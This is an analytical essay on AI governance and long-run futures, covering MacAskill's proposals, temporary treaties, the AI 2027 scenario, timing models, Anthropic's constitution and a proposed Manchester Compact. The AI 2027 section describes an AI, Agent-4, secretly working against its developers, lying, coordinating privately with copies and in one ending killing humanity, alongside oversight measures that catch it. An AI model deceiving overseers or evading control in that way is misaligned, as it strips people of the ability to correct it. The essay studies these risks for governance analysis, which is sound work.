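One early choice is which values to give AI systems. Much safety work aims at AI that accepts correction, or that people can contain if it misbehaves. MacAskill also wants AI that tries to do good. If people stay in charge, they will probably rely heavily on AI advice, and an AI with moral character might talk a president out of a selfish plan that a merely obedient AI would help carry out. If AI takes over anyway, a system that cares somewhat about people might leave them the Earth and use only resources outside the solar system. MacAskill would rather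 teach AI a good way of thinking about ethics than a fixed set of values, because an AI that thinks in a slightly flawed way may correct its mistakes, whereas one with slightly flawed values will tend to keep them. He doubts that companies will do this, since they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

His example of a small change to the rules is a clause in a new law or treaty saying that nobody may claim anything outside the solar system without international agreement. He thinks that by default, whoever reaches a resource in space first may keep it forever. An advocate might get the clause adopted without much resistance, because hardly anyone in government expects travel that far to matter soon. If AI then made such travel possible within a few years, negotiators would already have the clause as a starting point.

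Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is the model for temporary agreements. Its members began under interim agreements, started to negotiate definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The expiry date helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. A treaty on building AGI could work the same way. It could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, in case AI speeds everything up.

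### How the proposals do on the four requirements

None of these proposals comes with evidence that the world is near a boundary. Extra work on giving AI better values matters most if good values are neither too easy nor too hard to achieve. If nearly any decent training leads to good values, companies will succeed without extra help, and if only perfect training does, a little extra help won't be enough. The space clause matters only if later negotiations are close enough for a default to decide them. A temporary agreement matters only if countries would otherwise have signed a permanent one.

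The space clause looks the most likely to persist, because it has to survive only until settlement begins. If star systems are easy to defend, the division made at that point could last by itself. But a country can leave the existing Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice, and one about to reach the stars first would have a strong reason to leave. Good values in today's models have to survive retraining and replacement many times. A temporary agreement doesn't have to last, as long as the parties still have a choice when it expires.

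The proposals also differ in how much their supporters need to know about the right direction. Giving AI a moral outlook requires knowing roughly which outlook is good. Supporters of the space clause don't need to know how to divide the galaxy, which MacAskill says he doesn't know, but they do need to believe that agreement is better than a land grab. That belief is plausible but not certain, because requiring agreement could give the worst governments a veto.

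Robustness to errors in the model is the hardest requirement to meet. Training an AI to act on its own moral views may make it less willing to accept correction, so the training could be good if those views are right but disastrous if they are wrong. Putting responsible people in charge has a similar problem. In one model in Forethought's essay, the value of the future is the product of how well people handle several separate challenges. If there are five challenges, and independent decision-makers each have a 50 percent chance of handling theirs perfectly and otherwise score zero, the expected value is about 3 percent of the maximum. A single leader who has a 40 percent chance of handling all five perfectly, and otherwise scores zero on all of them, would achieve 40 percent. But if the value is the average of the five scores, the independent decision-makers achieve 50 percent and the leader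 still achieves 40. So the case for concentrating power can depend on a choice of formula that nobody can test. MacAskill himself gives several reasons against seizing power for a good cause, including that people often misjudge who is responsible, especially when judging themselves.

### Keeping options open

Delay requires less knowledge of which outcome to aim for than the other approaches do. Suppose the world has to choose between two permanent arrangements, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and today's governments have a 55 percent chance of choosing the better one. If governments in twenty years would have an 80 percent chance, waiting raises the expected value from 55 to 80, even if nobody today knows which arrangement is better.

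The case for delay depends on later decision-makers choosing better. They might not if an autocrat comes to power in the meantime, which is why MacAskill includes preventing autocracy among the ways to keep options open. The case also depends on being able to trust whoever enforces the delay. In the example, waiting is better only if there is less than about a 31 percent chance that the enforcer takes permanent control and produces an outcome worth nothing. That limit falls to about 8 percent if later governments would choose correctly only 60 percent of the time.

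Hanson's objection that the guardians of an open future could close it applies here, and MacAskill accepts much of it in his essay. Whoever builds superintelligence would decide whom it obeys, and could become something like a world government without planning to. MacAskill therefore prefers a multilateral project, a balanced coalition of democracies, or a leading country in which several companies share power. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States had a majority of the votes under the interim agreements and gave it up in the definitive ones. But an AGI project, unlike a satellite network, might be able to coerce its members, and an expiry date would have little effect if nobody outside the project could enforce it.

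In the cubic equation, keeping options open means staying near zero, so somebody has to either keep pushing the state back or weaken the feedback until leads shrink by themselves. Measures that spread power are meant to weaken the feedback. For example, a government could buy its military AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could help stage a coup. Such measures rely less on good intentions than having a guardian who keeps pushing the state back.

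AI Futures Project published a much larger plan for delay, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

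The plan calls for open publication of AI research. One reader wanted to restrict what researchers may share, because someone could discover and publish a method so efficient that superintelligence would no longer need large data centres. Someone replied that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would stop either government from secretly running an efficient method if both had it. Openness and secrecy could each end the delay early, so the plan's supporters do, after all, need some knowledge of which way each policy would push the outcome.

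### Scenarios with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) tells a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most of its research. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

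In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI systems spread through the government and the army and eventually kill everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from communicating privately, brings in dozens of outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement is less capable but reasons in plain English, so people can read what it is planning. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. People stay in control, although a small committee holds most of the power.

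The story is a less clear case of extreme sensitivity than it looks. One changed vote would have produced a tie, but the endings differ in much more than the vote. Eli Lifland agreed in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that people get lucky in several places in the slowdown ending. The team had tried for a while to write a good ending that worked even if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but couldn't make one seem realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Suppose four more things have to go right after the vote, each with a probability of 50 percent. Voting to slow down then raises the chance of a good outcome from zero to about 6 percent, which may make it well worth doing but is far from deciding the future.

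Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They would have had that reason to include the fork even if no real vote could matter that much. They also don't present the slowdown ending as a recommendation.

A story can also make early choices look more lasting than they are if it includes too few surprises. Lifland explained to AXRP that if an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about 67 percent. The team tried to avoid this mistake, but Lifland thinks they probably still included too few surprises.

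*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor dominates. In "Plateau", progress stalls by late 2026, and in 2027 a leading company tries one last, very large training run. If the run fails, cheap AI with modest abilities spreads peacefully. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cybercrime follows. The ending depends on whether a technical method works, which nobody in the story can choose. The rival's later decision to release its model also matters, because nobody can take back a model once its parameters are on the internet.

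"Plateau" opens with AI progress stalling in 2026, which did not happen. *AI 2027* has been more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Forecasts moved back towards the scenario early in 2026, when Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully replaces human programmers at a leading company shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, says many of the scenario's specific predictions now look remarkably close.

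These results test the part of the story before the fork, so they don't show whether the vote would matter. However, AI Futures Project found the top American companies only 0 to 2 months apart, whereas *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind. A company with so small a lead can't pause for three months and stay ahead, so a vote inside one company would probably decide less than it does in the story. The group has since written *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong American rivals one month behind.

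Scenario writing could provide better evidence about what experts believe. Researchers could give many writers the same story up to the vote, decide the vote's outcome for each writer by coin toss, and ask them to continue the story without knowing that other versions exist. If the endings hardly differed between the two groups, that would suggest that the writers don't consider the vote decisive, but it wouldn't be direct evidence of how much the vote would actually matter.

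### When to act

An early push can usually be smaller than a later one, but the planner knows less about which direction is better. The cubic equation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a planner can reverse the outcome, the better ending is worth 100 units more than the worse one, and each push reduces the planner's payoff by 100 units times its size. The earlier table gives the required size for a start 0.01 away from level. The planner's chance of judging correctly which ending is better starts at 51 percent and rises by five percentage points per time unit.

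| Time | Cost of the push | Chance of judging correctly | Average gain after the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 51% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 56% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 61% | 14.6 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 66% | 12.3 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 71% | −5.9 |

The gain at time 2, for example, is 61 percent of 100 minus 39 percent of 100, minus the cost of 7.4. So the best time to push is after the start but before the evidence is clearest. If learning added only two percentage points per time unit, the best time would be 1.

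The planner also has to know how fast the feedback is. Suppose the feedback is equally likely to run at the expected speed or twice as fast, while learning continues at the old pace. In the fast case, a push planned for time 2 would take 47.9 units, and the planner would do better to give up. On average, waiting until time 2 is worth 7.3 units and acting at time 1 is worth 7.0, so uncertainty about speed removes almost all the advantage of waiting.

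In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord bases his advice on uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. His median date is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that governments can't wait for certainty, because by the time it comes, only crude responses will be left. They should hedge against early AI, since the world is least prepared for it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so work that takes that long to pay off, such as writing a book or founding a research field, will probably still be in time.

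Whether a measure helps or harms can depend on when transformative AI arrives. Ord points out that export controls may preserve an American lead if it arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2035, China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and the controls could have helped China get ahead. A planner would then have to judge the date correctly to know whether the controls would help or harm.

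Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests weighing each possible date for AI's arrival by its probability and by how much good an effort would do if that date were right. If AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early and an 80 percent chance of arriving late, work that helps only in the early case has to be more than four times as effective as work that helps only in the late case to be the better choice. *Which questions can't we punt?* says that some questions can wait, because better thinkers, including AI systems, will be available later. It still recommends a little early work on them in case that turns out to be wrong.

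### Claude's constitution and the Manchester Compact

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and sets firm rules only for some very dangerous cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical principles, because today's models may have flawed values that nobody has noticed. In the terms used here, the constitution changes the current state by giving AI particular values, including that of keeping options open.

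Anthropic's constitution for Claude can have lasting effects only if training gives Claude the values it describes. *AI 2027* points out about a similar document that a company can train a model on its principles but can't yet check whether the model has adopted them. The values also have to pass to later models. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with this constitution and could replace this one too. Its effects would last longer if later models learned from Claude's writing, if other companies copied the constitution, or if AI systems trained on it were running important institutions when those became hard to change. The constitution would also make little lasting difference if every company was about to adopt similar principles anyway.

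Whether the lasting effect would be good depends on who oversees the AI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems accept human control, which gives a small committee power over everyone else. An AI that supports oversight keeps options open for the public only if the public has some control over the overseers.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

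To have lasting effects, the compact would need the support of the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and some way to detect cheating. *AI 2027* discusses the strictest kind of agreement, under which both countries switch off their AI chips. A hidden data centre with 5 percent of a country's former computing power could still do research about 5 percent as fast. Over ten years it would make six months of progress at the old speed, which is more than the recent gap between the top American companies. An agreement that lets companies continue their research would be harder to check. The compact would also have to survive changes of government, and a period in which companies that leave decisions to AI may earn more than those that keep people involved.

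The word "always" makes the British proposal permanent, unlike MacAskill's temporary agreements. The proposal would help prevent an early and irreversible transfer of power to AI, but enforcing it permanently would also rule out giving AI systems more authority after they had proved trustworthy. MacAskill worries that people might give helpful and moral AI too little influence over important decisions. If countries had to renew the compact every ten years, people who know more about AI could decide how much authority to give it, but any country that had gained a lead would also have a regular opportunity to withdraw.
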